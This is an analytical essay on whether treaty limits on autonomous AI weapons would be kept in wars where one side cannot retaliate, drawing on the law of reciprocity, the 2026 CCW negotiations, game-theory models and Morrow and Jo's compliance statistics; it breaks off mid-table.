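# Would rules restricting AI weapons hold when one side cannot retaliate?

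## What reciprocity means in war, and which rules on AI weapons exist

Reciprocity in war means responding to the other side's conduct in kind. An army has a reason to feed its prisoners if the enemy holds some of its soldiers, and a government has a reason not to use its poison gas if the enemy has some too. The laws of war, also known as international humanitarian law, are the treaties and customary rules that limit conduct in armed conflict. For much of the laws' history, states wrote them on the assumption that each side could punish the other's violations.

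Governments disagree over whether to add rules for weapons that rely on artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose a state has drones that can find and attack people without an operator's approval, and it has ratified a treaty against using them that way. It is fighting an armed group that has rifles, mortars and a few manually flown quadcopters. If the state's commanders release the drones over a valley to attack anyone carrying a gun, the group cannot respond in kind. For the state to keep the treaty, something other than fear of retaliation would have to hold it back, such as its own military lawyers or the risk that its leaders would lose support among voters and allies. The state might also hold back because the drones hit the wrong people too often to be useful. That would still count as compliance, which means conduct that matches the rule, whatever the motive.

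### How the threat of retaliation can be missing

The group in the hills lacks the weapon. This is the most obvious gap and perhaps the least durable, since a group that has no autonomous weapons this year may build some next year. The International Committee of the Red Cross writes in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that these weapons are already in use and "spreading fast".

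Owning the weapon does not help the group much if it cannot reach comparable targets. For example, the group might have a dozen autonomous drones with a range of twenty kilometres. If the state fights with aircraft and with machines that its crews steer from another continent, its soldiers, barracks and towns are out of range, and the drones can hit little except other machines.

The gap can also be purely legal. The victim may not be a party to the treaty, in which case a state that is can claim to owe it nothing under the treaty, even if the victim can retaliate. Armed groups can never formally join a weapons treaty because only states can ratify one, although some of the laws of war apply to them without their consent.

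All of these gaps exist at once in the hills. In a war between two drone-producing states, only one of which has joined the treaty, the legal gap may be the only one. Cheap drones could end the lack of weapons within a few years, but they would not solve the lack of reach, and signing the treaty would solve neither problem.

A side that cannot retaliate in kind may still retaliate by other means, such as shooting captives or firing rockets at a town. Such acts can deter, but they are a poor way to defend a rule about drones because they break different rules and the stronger side has to guess which of its own acts provoked them.

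### The legal status of reciprocity and reprisals

Older treaties made reciprocity a legal condition. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare applied only if every state in the war had joined it, a condition known as the *si omnes* ("if all") clause. Under the 1925 protocol against gas, states took on duties only toward other states that had joined, and many reserved the right to reply to gas with gas. States at war could also use belligerent reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make an enemy stop its own violations.

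States removed most reciprocity from the laws of war during the twentieth century. The 1929 convention on prisoners of war already required states to respect it "in all circumstances", and the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 repeat the phrase in their common first article. The 1949 conventions outlaw reprisals against the people they protect, such as prisoners and the wounded. Additional Protocol I of 1977 extends the ban to civilians in general for the states that have joined it, which the United States has not. These treaties do not ban reprisals against enemy troops who are still fighting. A state could in principle answer a forbidden weapon with the same weapon, unless the weapons treaty itself rules that out. Limits on autonomous weapons would mostly govern their use against such troops, and a side without these weapons could not respond in kind.

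States discuss autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Under its Article 7, parties remain bound toward one another when a non-member enters the war, so one non-member no longer releases everyone from the rules. Parties are bound toward the non-member only if it accepts and applies the rules. A 2001 amendment extends the convention to civil wars for the states that accept it, but it allows later protocols to set their own scope. A future protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore exclude civil wars.

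Scholars disagree about how much these reforms achieved. The lawyer Theodor Meron described them as the "humanization" of humanitarian law. On his account, the standards are right in themselves, and a state must follow them whatever its opponent does. Sean Watts argues in *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) that the treaties of the late twentieth century softened reciprocity, but that it still guides how states interpret and apply the law. He distinguishes "obligational" reciprocity, which applies the law only between parties with parallel legal commitments, from "observational" reciprocity, which lets a party suspend or end its compliance when the other side breaks the law.

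In *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* (2019), the political scientist Peeler argues that states took reciprocity out of the law's primary rules, which impose duties, but kept it in the secondary rules, which settle when those duties apply. The distinction comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The conditions for who counts as a prisoner of war are one example of these secondary rules. A government can deny protection by finding that the enemy does not meet the conditions, without claiming a right to retaliate. Under an AI weapons rule, a government could similarly find that the weapon or the conflict falls outside the rule's definitions.

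Peeler also points to "strategic reciprocity", which states use as a policy tool regardless of what the treaty requires. The evidence is two American decisions about detainees from groups that did not keep the Geneva rules. The United States still gave Viet Cong detainees prisoner-of-war status, because it worried about Americans held by the North Vietnamese and Viet Cong. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it denied that status to Taliban and al-Qaeda detainees, when there was no similar group of American captives to worry about. Peeler predicts that the United States will protect members of an insurgent group if the group can do it serious harm, and otherwise will not.

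If that is right in general, the outlook for the hills is poor. But the claim rests on one country, one rule and two wars, and the wars differed in more than the number of captives. The Bush administration also wanted intelligence from interrogations that the prisoner-of-war convention would have restricted. On the other hand, the treatment of prisoners is a hard test for the theory, because the duty to treat them decently has deep roots in American law and military culture. If reciprocity shapes decisions about prisoners, it would likely shape decisions about a new rule on drones at least as much.

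Peeler's later essay, *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (Lieber Institute, 2025), broadens the idea further to include the legitimacy and support that states expect from allies and the wider international community in return for restraint. Such expectations surely exist, but if every hoped-for benefit counts as reciprocity, it is hard to name a case without it. "Reciprocity" is better reserved for the threat to answer in kind, and pressure or reward from states, courts and publics that are not fighting is better treated separately, as third-party enforcement.

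Meron's reading describes well what the Geneva Conventions demand. But a forecast depends on what governments do when nobody can punish them, and the words "in all circumstances" are weak evidence of that.

### Autonomous weapons and targeting software

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The ICRC points out that its users will probably not know whom or what it will strike, or when and where. AI targeting support is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. The two can use similar algorithms and do similar harm, but the international talks deal almost entirely with autonomous weapons.

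The talks take place in a Group of Governmental Experts under the CCW, which on 4 September 2026 adopted by consensus a set of "elements" for a possible agreement. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. They exclude cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and the timing.

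Because of that exclusion, the text does not cover most targeting support. Formally, an officer who approves a machine's list of names has chosen each target and the hour of the strike. The classification would be the same whether the officer spent an hour or ten seconds on each name, at least on a literal reading. Under the elements, states should guard against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, but only for autonomous weapons.

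For those weapons, the elements call for a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of operations, and a way to switch the weapon off where feasible. They also affirm that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC objected that the experts had mostly restated general principles. The elements omit two bans that the ICRC wants, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The second ban had wide support but was dropped from the final version.

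None of this has legal force of its own. States agree that the general laws of war, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, cover autonomous weapons. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes binding international standards specific to such weapons as "virtually non-existent".

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 parties hold a review conference every five years. Supporters of a treaty had aimed for years to get a mandate to negotiate a protocol at the conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. A protocol is a binding add-on to the convention for one type of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

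States made several competing proposals. The United States argued in a working paper that a non-binding text would be best, because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a protocol within a year. 日本時事新聞 compiled the terms below from the conference papers.

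| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states led by Austria and others | New protocol | Draft to the parties in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft to the parties in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the parties in 2028 | 10 a year |

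*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night, though Løvold openly sides with the treaty's supporters and relies in part on what delegates said in the corridors. Russia had blocked the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening the operative parts of the 2028 protocol proposal were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the wording changed from "protocol" to "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone could explain, and later to "instrument". At about two on Saturday morning the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

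Accounts differ on who was to blame for the collapse of the talks. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, attributes it to Russian objections. The legal news service Jurist blames both the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which raised procedural objections and insisted that existing law already governs the technology. The two accounts are consistent if the United States had opposed the substance from the start and Russia fought over the wording at the end.

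Counts of the states that wanted binding rules vary. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots put the number at 98, which according to Jurist includes states that were only open to negotiating. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, cites a Swiss report of nearly 100, while Bot Mutiny gives more than 100. Any of these would be a large majority of the convention's 128 parties, if all the states counted are parties. Support also seems to have grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the experts' draft, and a year later there were more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

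The outcome does go further than the 2023 mandate, which told the experts to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument. They must now write the instrument itself. They meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and for another ten days in 2028. Their 2028 report must recommend what legal form the text should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Since the experts also work by consensus, Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028, as they blocked a negotiation mandate in 2026.

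### Votes and declarations outside the convention

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no state has a veto there. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a draft urging the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞. Such resolutions reflect governments' public positions but do not oblige any state to give up a weapon.

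For asymmetric wars, which states oppose the rules matters more than how many support them. The United States, Russia and Israel have all fought much weaker enemies in recent decades. A protocol that the majority adopted without them would still leave a legal gap, this time because the strong state would be outside the treaty. 日本時事新聞 raises a similar concern about Japan, which might take on duties that its neighbours and its main ally do not share.

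Voluntary declarations are broader and cover military AI in general, including systems that support targeting. The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Summits produced a "Call to Action" in The Hague in 2023 and a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024. None of these texts includes a procedure for establishing that a state has broken its commitments.

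### No treaty whose compliance anyone could measure

No treaty on AI weapons exists, so researchers have no binding text against which to count violations. The 2026 elements are a poor substitute because a phrase such as "suitable limits on duration" gives an observer little to check, and no state has committed to following it. National policies on autonomous weapons exist, but a government can rewrite its own policy in the middle of a war.

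The closest formal precedent is the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which had 111 parties in May 2026. States banned those lasers before any army had used them in war. Banning autonomous weapons would be harder because they are already on the battlefield and armies would have to give them up.

Every forecast about AI weapons rules therefore relies on comparisons with other rules, and a comparison is better when both cases have a similar imbalance in the ability to retaliate. Gas attacks on people who had no gas resemble the drones over the valley. A state that keeps a landmine ban against an enemy outside the treaty is a different case, since that enemy may have plenty of mines and be able to use them.

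## What game theory predicts when one side cannot retaliate

Political scientists usually model reciprocity as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate. In any single round, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. In *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton used the game to show how cooperation based on reciprocity can start "in an asocial world" and hold its own against many other strategies. In war, cooperating means keeping a rule, such as a limit on autonomous weapons. Whether the rule holds depends on how much the victim of a violation can hurt the violator, and simple algebra gives the minimum needed.

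### The condition for compliance

In this game, each month of fighting is one round. The stronger state receives R in a month when both sides comply, T when it alone violates, and P when both violate. T is larger than R, since otherwise the state would have no reason to break the rule. The weight of the future, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next month's payoff counts compared with this month's. It is lower if the government is impatient or if the war may end soon.

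Suppose the weaker side complies until the first violation and then violates every month for the rest of the war. Within this game no response is harsher, so if it fails to deter the state, milder ones will fail too. A state that always complies collects R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A state that breaks the rule collects T once and P from then on, for a total of T + dP/(1 − d). Complying pays at least as well if

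R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d).

As long as T is larger than P, this simplifies to

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The fraction divides what the state gains from a month of violating alone by what it loses each month once the victim retaliates. The table sets T at 5 and R at 3 and varies P. *Repeated Games*, an online text on game theory, uses the same T and R, with P at 1.

| State's payoff once both sides violate (P) | Smallest d at which complying pays | Expected length of the war at that d, if d is just the chance of another month |
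|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 months |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 5 months |
| 3.5 | None (the formula gives 1.33) | – |
| 5 (no retaliation) | None | – |

When P is 3.5, the weaker side's retaliation lowers the state's payoff from 5 to 3.5, but that is still more than the 3 it would receive if both sides complied. The state prefers a war in which both sides use the weapon to one in which neither does, so the threat of retaliation does not deter it. An armed group with a dozen short-range drones could be the weaker side in this case. The threat fails as soon as P reaches R, which can happen long before the group loses its ability to retaliate.

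These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured T, R or P for a real weapon, and a government could hardly do so in the middle of a war. But in real cases too, the less the victim's retaliation hurts, the more the state has to care about the future to keep to the rules. If retaliation hurts too little, no amount of concern for the future is enough.

A weaker side can also try to lower P by breaking other rules. The political scientist James Morrow describes one attempt in draft chapters for a New York University seminar, IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009). In 1942 Japan passed a law that made air raids on its territory punishable by death. A Japanese colonel later testified that the law was meant to frighten American mothers into starting an anti-war movement. The raids went on, and one in June 1945 destroyed 22 percent of the buildings in Fukuoka. On 15 August,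 when there were no more raids to deter, officers there listened to the emperor's surrender broadcast and then beheaded seventeen captured American airmen.

### Adding costs that do not come from the enemy

If the weaker side cannot retaliate at all, the state receives T every month and d drops out of the problem. A longer war just gives it more months of gain. Someone or something other than the enemy has to make the violation costly. Let k be the cost for each month of violation and q the probability that whoever imposes the cost finds out. The state then compares R with T − qk, and it complies only if

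qk ≥ T − R.

With the same payoffs as before, the state complies only if the expected penalty is at least 2. If the penalty k is 4 and the probability of detection q is 0.9, the expected penalty is 3.6 and the state complies. If q falls to 0.3 and k stays at 4, the expected penalty is 1.2 and the state violates the rule. To prevent that, k would have to rise to about 6.7. Violations involving AI weapons may be hard to detect because a strike can look the same from the ground whether a person or a program chose the target.

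The condition assumes that the state suffers k every month, but outrage tends to fade. Suppose instead that the state suffers k only once and then goes on violating. If d is 0.8, its total gain is 2/(1 − 0.8), or 10, so a k of 4 is too small to deter it even if detection is certain.

Retaliation too weak to deter a violation by itself can still help. With P at 3.5 and d at 0.8, violating is worth an average of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 3.8 a month, so outside costs have to make up only 0.8 instead of 2. A k of 4 is then enough even when q is 0.3. This holds only if outsiders keep imposing the cost after the weaker side starts violating too. They may stop, because the first violator can by then describe its own use of the weapon as a response.

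### Morrow's model of the laws of war

The simple game assumes that both sides agree on what the rule is, that each can see what the other does, and that governments control their soldiers. Morrow's model deals with all three.

Even when d is high enough for compliance to be stable, mutual violation is also stable, because a side that expects the other to violate does best by violating too. *The Laws of War, Common Conjectures, and Legal Systems in International Politics* (Morrow, 2002) explains treaties as a written form of the shared expectation that leads to one outcome rather than the other. A treaty defines which acts count as violations and when each side should expect a response. Ratifying it, or refusing to, publicly signals a state's intent. Japan never ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners of war, and it mistreated prisoners in the Second World War.

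In a rule on AI weapons, a phrase like "suitable limits on duration" creates little shared expectation, because two armies can behave quite differently and each believe it is complying. Pressing reluctant states to join could also backfire. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's 2014 book, the lawyer Chilton points out that if ratification works by revealing what states are willing to accept, ratification under pressure reveals less.

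Morrow argues in the 2002 article that the laws of war succeed only if the parties comply on their own or if reciprocal sanctions deter those who would not. When one side cannot retaliate, the laws can succeed only if the other side complies on its own.

*Modeling Minutia* (Morrow 2009) models the incentives of governments in a war fought as a series of battles, which move the front back and forth between fixed positions. Each battle costs both sides something, and either can give up and concede the stakes. Before each battle, both governments decide how many of their soldiers will violate the rule, and in the model they always choose all or none. Violations raise a side's chance of winning the battle and impose costs on the enemy, but also cost the violator something. A government acting on its own gains from violations if the added chance of winning, multiplied by the difference between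 winning and losing the battle, exceeds that cost. For example, if the battle would shift the government's prospects by 40 percent of the war's stakes and violations add five percentage points to its chance of winning, it gains from violations that cost it less than 2 percent of the stakes.

If neither side gains from its own violations, they need no agreement. If each gains from its own violations but is worse off when both violate than when neither does, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and the threat of retaliation can enforce a rule. But retaliation cannot enforce a rule if the victim would only make its own position worse by violating, because the stronger side knows the victim would not carry out the threat. Retaliation also fails if the stronger side prefers a war in which both violate to one in which neither does, as in the example with P at 3.5.

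Even when the threat of retaliation is real, its effect depends on how strong each side is. An agreement is hardest to sustain when one side is a single battle away from victory, because that side will face retaliation only if it loses the battle. If it has a 90 percent chance of winning, it has a 10 percent chance of being punished. Morrow concludes that the stronger side is more likely to break an agreement, all else equal. But Morrow's IILJ draft also notes that a state confident of winning may see no need to break the rules, or may break them to shock the weaker side into an early surrender. The draft leaves open which effect is larger.

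The model fits some asymmetric wars poorly. It assumes that a side wins the war by winning enough battles, but an armed group can lose nearly every battle for years and keep fighting. Chilton notes that Morrow's book covers only wars between states, while wars within states have become more common.

The model also predicts that if violations help in the first battle, they should start early, because a government that waits loses that advantage in every battle until it breaks the rules. A first violation late in the war should come from the side that is close to winning, contrary to the common view that desperate losers break the rules. Morrow tested both predictions on twentieth-century wars. If the early timing holds for autonomous weapons, outside pressure has to be credible before the war begins, because an army that trusts its drones will break the rules before the first news reports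 appear.

The formal results in *Modeling Minutia* depend only on retaliation. Morrow adds audience costs as a second means of enforcement for treaties that many states have joined. A state then complies if the military gain from breaking its commitment is smaller than the audience costs. The term comes from research on international crises. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), by the political scientists Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, uses it for the penalty leaders suffer when they back down before an opponent. For the laws of war, it means the penalty for publicly accepting a rule and then publicly breaking it. The article also suggests that a country may accept a relatively large audience cost today, but only if it expects a stable peace to follow. By the same logic, a government might put up with outrage over a forbidden weapon if it thought the weapon would end the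 war for good.

The model also includes noise, meaning violations that a government did not intend. Soldiers kill prisoners or loot against orders, and bombs land in the wrong place. The other side sees the act but not what was ordered. If it retaliates against every incident, it may start a cycle of reprisals that neither government wanted, but if it overlooks them, the enemy may stop disciplining its troops. Morrow expects less noise for chemical weapons than for the treatment of prisoners, because soldiers can use chemical weapons only if their commanders supply them, while any soldier with a rifle can violate the rules on prisoners.

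When the victim cannot retaliate, noise cannot start a spiral of retaliation, but it lowers q because a government can pass off a deliberate policy of violations as a series of mistakes. With autonomous weapons, the government can also blame malfunctions.

### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

So far, reciprocity has meant an exchange between two enemies. In *Reciprocity in international relations* (International Organization, 1986), the political scientist Robert Keohane called this specific reciprocity, in which particular partners exchange things of equivalent value. In diffuse reciprocity, a player deals with a group rather than with one partner, the equivalence is looser, and norms of obligation matter more.

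Specific reciprocity has weaknesses even between equals. If both sides know which round will be the last, both will violate the rules in that round because neither can be punished afterwards. Expecting this, they have no reason to comply in the round before, and so on back to the first. Keohane notes that a small amount of uncertainty about the other player can be enough to preserve cooperation. A victim may also refuse to retaliate. After Shiite gunmen hijacked an American airliner in June 1985, the United States could have seized innocent Shiites as hostages, but that would be wrong under many ethical doctrines. A government that thinks it immoral to let a machine decide whom to kill would be in a similar position if an enemy's autonomous drones attacked its troops.

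Diffuse reciprocity can work even if the victim has no power. A state might restrain its drones over the valley because it wants other states to restrain theirs, in this war or a later one. In the model, this is a source of k. But Keohane points out that this kind of cooperation depends on the group of states continuing to function, which creates two problems. First, one state's violation may do little damage to the group as a whole, so each state is tempted to leave the restraint to others. Second, the other states have to care how a member treats people outside the group. If they see armed groups as outsiders whom the rule does not protect, the state can use its drones against them and still expect restraint from its peers.

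### Where the other costs could come from

Domestic audiences are the most familiar candidate, since voters can remove a leader who breaks a commitment. One common explanation of why voters would care is that leaders who depend on broad support protect their own people from retaliation. But Morrow notes in an IILJ draft that no leader draws support from enemy soldiers or civilians. So in an asymmetric war where the enemy cannot hit back, the leader's supporters have nothing to fear from a violation, and this part of k disappears. That leaves voters who object to the act itself or want their country to keep its word.

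Third parties can punish violations by withholding weapons, imposing sanctions or holding trials. Courts have mostly tried the losing side. In December 1948 a military commission convicted the colonel from Fukuoka and 24 other Japanese officers of murdering the captured airmen and other prisoners, but no tribunal examined the fire raid. A strong state that expects to win therefore has less reason to fear trials than to fear that its allies will stop supplying it with weapons.

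Armies also have their own reasons to limit violence. Benvenisti and Cohen (2013), in *War is Governance*, reject both morality and reciprocity as explanations of the laws of war. They start instead from relations inside the state, where a principal has to control an agent. If the rules help a government control its own army, they are useful to it whether or not the enemy can retaliate.

In Morrow's model of discipline, the government decides how closely to watch its soldiers. If this takes few resources, it does enough to deter every violation, and if it takes many, it does nothing. The model assumes that the government wants its soldiers to comply, so discipline gives little protection against violations that are government policy. Discipline may also matter less for autonomous weapons. Morrow quotes an American commander in Iraq who avoided harsh tactics partly because, without care, "your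 discipline will break down." Soldiers who get used to brutality may turn it on others. Drones don't form such habits, although the people who send them might.

A government may also hold back because it worries about future enemies. The armed group in the hills has no autonomous weapons, but the state's next opponent may have thousands and may cite the state's use of them against this group as a precedent. This concern doesn't require sympathy for the victims, but the government must believe that its own restraint would influence that opponent. If it expects everyone to use the weapons anyway, the concern gives it no reason to hold back.

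Some violations backfire. If drones kill farmers who carry rifles to guard their livestock, the farmers' relatives may join the group. The expected loss is high because it does not depend on foreign journalists or inspectors. The families know what happened, even if they cannot tell whether a person or a program picked the target. A violation that backfires badly enough pushes T below R, and the state then complies out of self-interest. This restraint lasts only as long as the weapon makes such mistakes, and better software could bring T back above R.

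### Restraint without calculation

Many scholars think that game theory misses how norms work. Constructivists, who study how shared ideas shape politics, argue that norms are tied to a state's identity, so a state that sees itself as law-abiding decides against killing prisoners without first weighing the consequences. The international lawyer Thomas Franck argued that rules themselves exert a pull towards compliance, which is stronger if a rule is clear, publicly affirmed, consistently applied and embedded in a wider body of law. On this view, people who had no means of retaliation could be safe from autonomous weapons even if nobody was watching.

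Morrow objects that explaining behaviour by norms can be circular, since scholars infer the norm from the same behaviour they use it to explain. Leaders' public justifications do not settle whether a norm guided them, because leaders have reasons to sound principled. The same objection applies to audience costs if scholars infer them from the compliance they are supposed to explain. Morrow concedes that the statistics cannot distinguish audience costs from standards that states have internalised. The word "norm" does not distinguish them either, because Keohane defines norms as standards of behaviour, some of which even a complete egoist could follow.

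If states calculate, compliance should break down once the military gain is large enough or the chance of detection small enough, whereas if norms restrain them without calculation, compliance should stay the same. The strongest evidence would be a government's internal records from a war in which it believed a forbidden weapon would help, expected no retaliation, was confident it could keep the use secret, and still refused. Records of an adviser warning that the story would leak would support the calculating view, while a cabinet that never discussed the option would support the constructivists. Such records usually stay closed for decades, and the cases that would count against the constructivists are secret violations, which are the hardest to find.

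In Morrow's model of the battlefield, soldiers differ in how averse they are to breaking a rule, and some are so averse that they would not break it first even if they expected no response. They may still break it to protect themselves if they expect the enemy to, but they have no such reason when the enemy cannot break it. A government could have a similar aversion, which would work like a k that it always incurs, with q equal to 1. This aversion would keep it from using autonomous drones that were slightly better than ordinary ones, but might give way if the drones could win the war.

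## Statistics on reciprocity and ratification in wars between states

Morrow's model predicts that the stronger side is more likely to break an agreement, and that treaties work best when both sides have joined and can punish each other. *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) introduced a dataset that can be used to test such claims. It covers every war between states on the Correlates of War project's standard list, from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. The wars are split into 111 pairs of enemies that actually fought each other. States under a single command count as one side, so Portugal's troops in the First World War count as British.

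Morrow and Jo judged the compliance of each side in each pair on nine issues: aerial bombing, ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners of war, the wounded, and declarations of war. Morrow analyses declarations of war separately because a side cannot retaliate in kind once the war has begun.

The figures below come from the 2009 draft chapters and may differ in detail from those in the published book, but the main findings are the same. According to the publisher's description, *Order within Anarchy* finds that joint ratification strengthens both compliance and reciprocity, that violations come early in wars, and that compliance varies with the scope for individual soldiers to break the rules. The book's statistical chapter, *Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century* (Morrow 2014), also covers largely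 the same questions as the draft. In the first article, published in 2006, Morrow and Jo reported that states respond more readily to violations by individuals than to violations that are state policy, but in the draft's main analysis the difference is not statistically significant.

### The compliance scale and the evidence behind it

Morrow and Jo scored each side's violations from 1 to 4 for seriousness and from 1 to 4 for frequency. Multiplying the two gives a score from 1 to 16, which Morrow groups into four levels. A case is one side's conduct towards one enemy on one issue, and the table shows the 947 cases with historical evidence.

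| Level | Meaning | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | No reported violations | 385 (41%) |
| High compliance | Only minor violations, or major ones that were rare | 306 (32%) |
| Low compliance | Frequent major violations, but the side did not ignore the rule entirely | 195 (21%) |
| Noncompliance | Major violations on a massive scale | 61 (6%) |

The quality of the evidence varies a lot. Morrow and Jo preferred academic histories to wartime newspapers, because historians have often separated real atrocities from propaganda, but some scores rest on a single sentence. When the sources had no information on one side, Morrow and Jo assigned it a standard score. For civilians, prisoners and the wounded, they assumed that a few soldiers had disobeyed orders and committed major violations, which counts as high compliance. For conduct at sea, they assumed no violations. They dropped cases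 that needed such an assumption for both sides.

About a quarter of the 1,066 observations in the main analysis include an assumed score for one side. Morrow therefore ran the analysis three times: with all observations weighted equally, with more weight on the well-documented ones, and without the assumed scores. The main results on reciprocity and ratification hold in all three.

### How closely the two sides matched each other

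The best test of reciprocity would use a dated list of every violation, but no such list exists for most wars because armies hide their own atrocities and invent the enemy's. Morrow instead tests whether the two sides' overall records in a war are correlated, and finds that they are. Both sides are at the same level in 580 of the 1,066 observations, and they differ by more than one level in only 76.

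A long and bitter war might make both armies behave worse, so similar records do not prove that either side was responding to the other. Morrow controls for the issue, the death rate, relative power, and which side started or lost the war, among other things. But if each side responds to the other, an ordinary regression exaggerates the response. To correct for this, Morrow ran a second analysis that replaces the enemy's actual record with one predicted from the enemy's own characteristics, such as whether it was a democracy. This requires the strong assumption that those characteristics affect the other side's conduct only through the enemy's record. All twelve estimates of reciprocity from this method were positive and statistically significant.

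When one side ignored a rule, the other ignored it too in only 12 of 60 cases. In 24 of the 60, the other side's compliance was high or full, although some of those scores may have been assumed.

### Ratification by both sides, one side or neither

A side responded more strongly to its enemy's violations if both had ratified the treaty. In Morrow's IILJ draft, the response was 26 to 43 percent stronger than when neither side had ratified, depending on whether the responding side was a democracy. It was 117 to 162 percent stronger than when only the responding side had ratified. In the second analysis, joint ratification roughly doubled the response, but that figure comes from comparing separate regressions, because the data were insufficient to estimate both effects at once.

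Stronger responses do little for a victim that cannot respond. Morrow also estimates whether ratification restrains a state apart from the enemy's response, which is what matters for the armed group in the hills. In the table, higher numbers mean more violations, and a difference of about 1.3 to 1.5 equals one full level of compliance. The baseline is a state that is not a democracy and has not ratified.

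| Type of state | Has not ratified | Only it has ratified | Both sides have ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.67 | −0.50 | −1.21 |
| Other | 0 | −0.01 | −0.99 |

Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record. Those that had ratified behaved better by most of a level, even when the enemy had not ratified. For other states, ratifying made practically no difference unless the enemy had ratified too. Morrow notes that the improvement in the last column may itself be a result of deterrence, since states that expect retaliation may never commit the first violation.

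The −0.50 estimate is the closest match in these statistics to a democracy that ratifies an AI weapons treaty and fights a non-member. It probably rests on about fourteen cases. The draft lists 92 cases in which only a democracy ratified and 14 in which only a non-democracy did, but the averages it reports are consistent only if those two labels are swapped. Fourteen cases are too few for much confidence in the estimate, even though it is statistically significant.

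Bombing accounts for part of the poor record of democracies that had not ratified. States drafted rules on aerial bombing several times in the twentieth century, but Morrow and Jo found no treaty on it that any state had ratified. Democracies ran most of the large bombing campaigns against civilians. Leaving out bombing cuts the excess violations of democracies that had not ratified by about a third. It also weakens the apparent benefit of ratification for democracies, which is then statistically significant only when well-documented cases are given more weight.

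Adding together both sides' compliance levels gives a score from 2, if both fully comply, to 8, if neither complies. The average score is 4.23 when only one side has ratified, 3.78 when both have and 3.74 when neither has. Morrow concludes from these averages that compliance is worst when only one side has ratified, and that unilateral restraint is "not a good thing".

The comparison with pairs in which neither side had ratified is misleading, however, because about 72 percent of those pairs concern bombing, gas, ceasefires or the sea, where compliance tends to be better. The share is about 40 percent in each of the other two groups. Once Morrow controls for this and other differences, compliance is slightly better with one-sided ratification than with none, though the difference is not reliable, and it is still worse than with joint ratification. So a state that joins a treaty alone misses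 much of the treaty's benefit, but the figures do not show that joining alone makes compliance worse than if neither side had joined.

These results don't prove that ratification changes conduct, since it may only signal what states already intend. Some results fit this explanation. Signing a treaty without ratifying it had no significant effect, and non-democracies violated treaties more often if they had attached reservations. If ratification is only a signal, persuading a reluctant government to join an AI weapons treaty would achieve less than the table suggests.

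When both sides had ratified a treaty, they did not respond more strongly to clear violations than to disputed ones, so the clarity of the law mattered less than Morrow expected. But the data include only ten cases of disputed violations under joint ratification, too few to show much about how states would treat a vague limit on autonomous weapons.

### Which rules states kept

The issue made at least as much difference to compliance as anything else Morrow measured. Compliance was about one level lower on the treatment of civilians, which has the worst record, than on gas and germ weapons, which have the best. The table ranks the issues from best to worst compliance after controls. The other columns, calculated from the draft's counts, show how many pairs of enemies had violations by neither side, one side or both.

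| Issue | Neither side | One side only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 79 | 14 | 9 |
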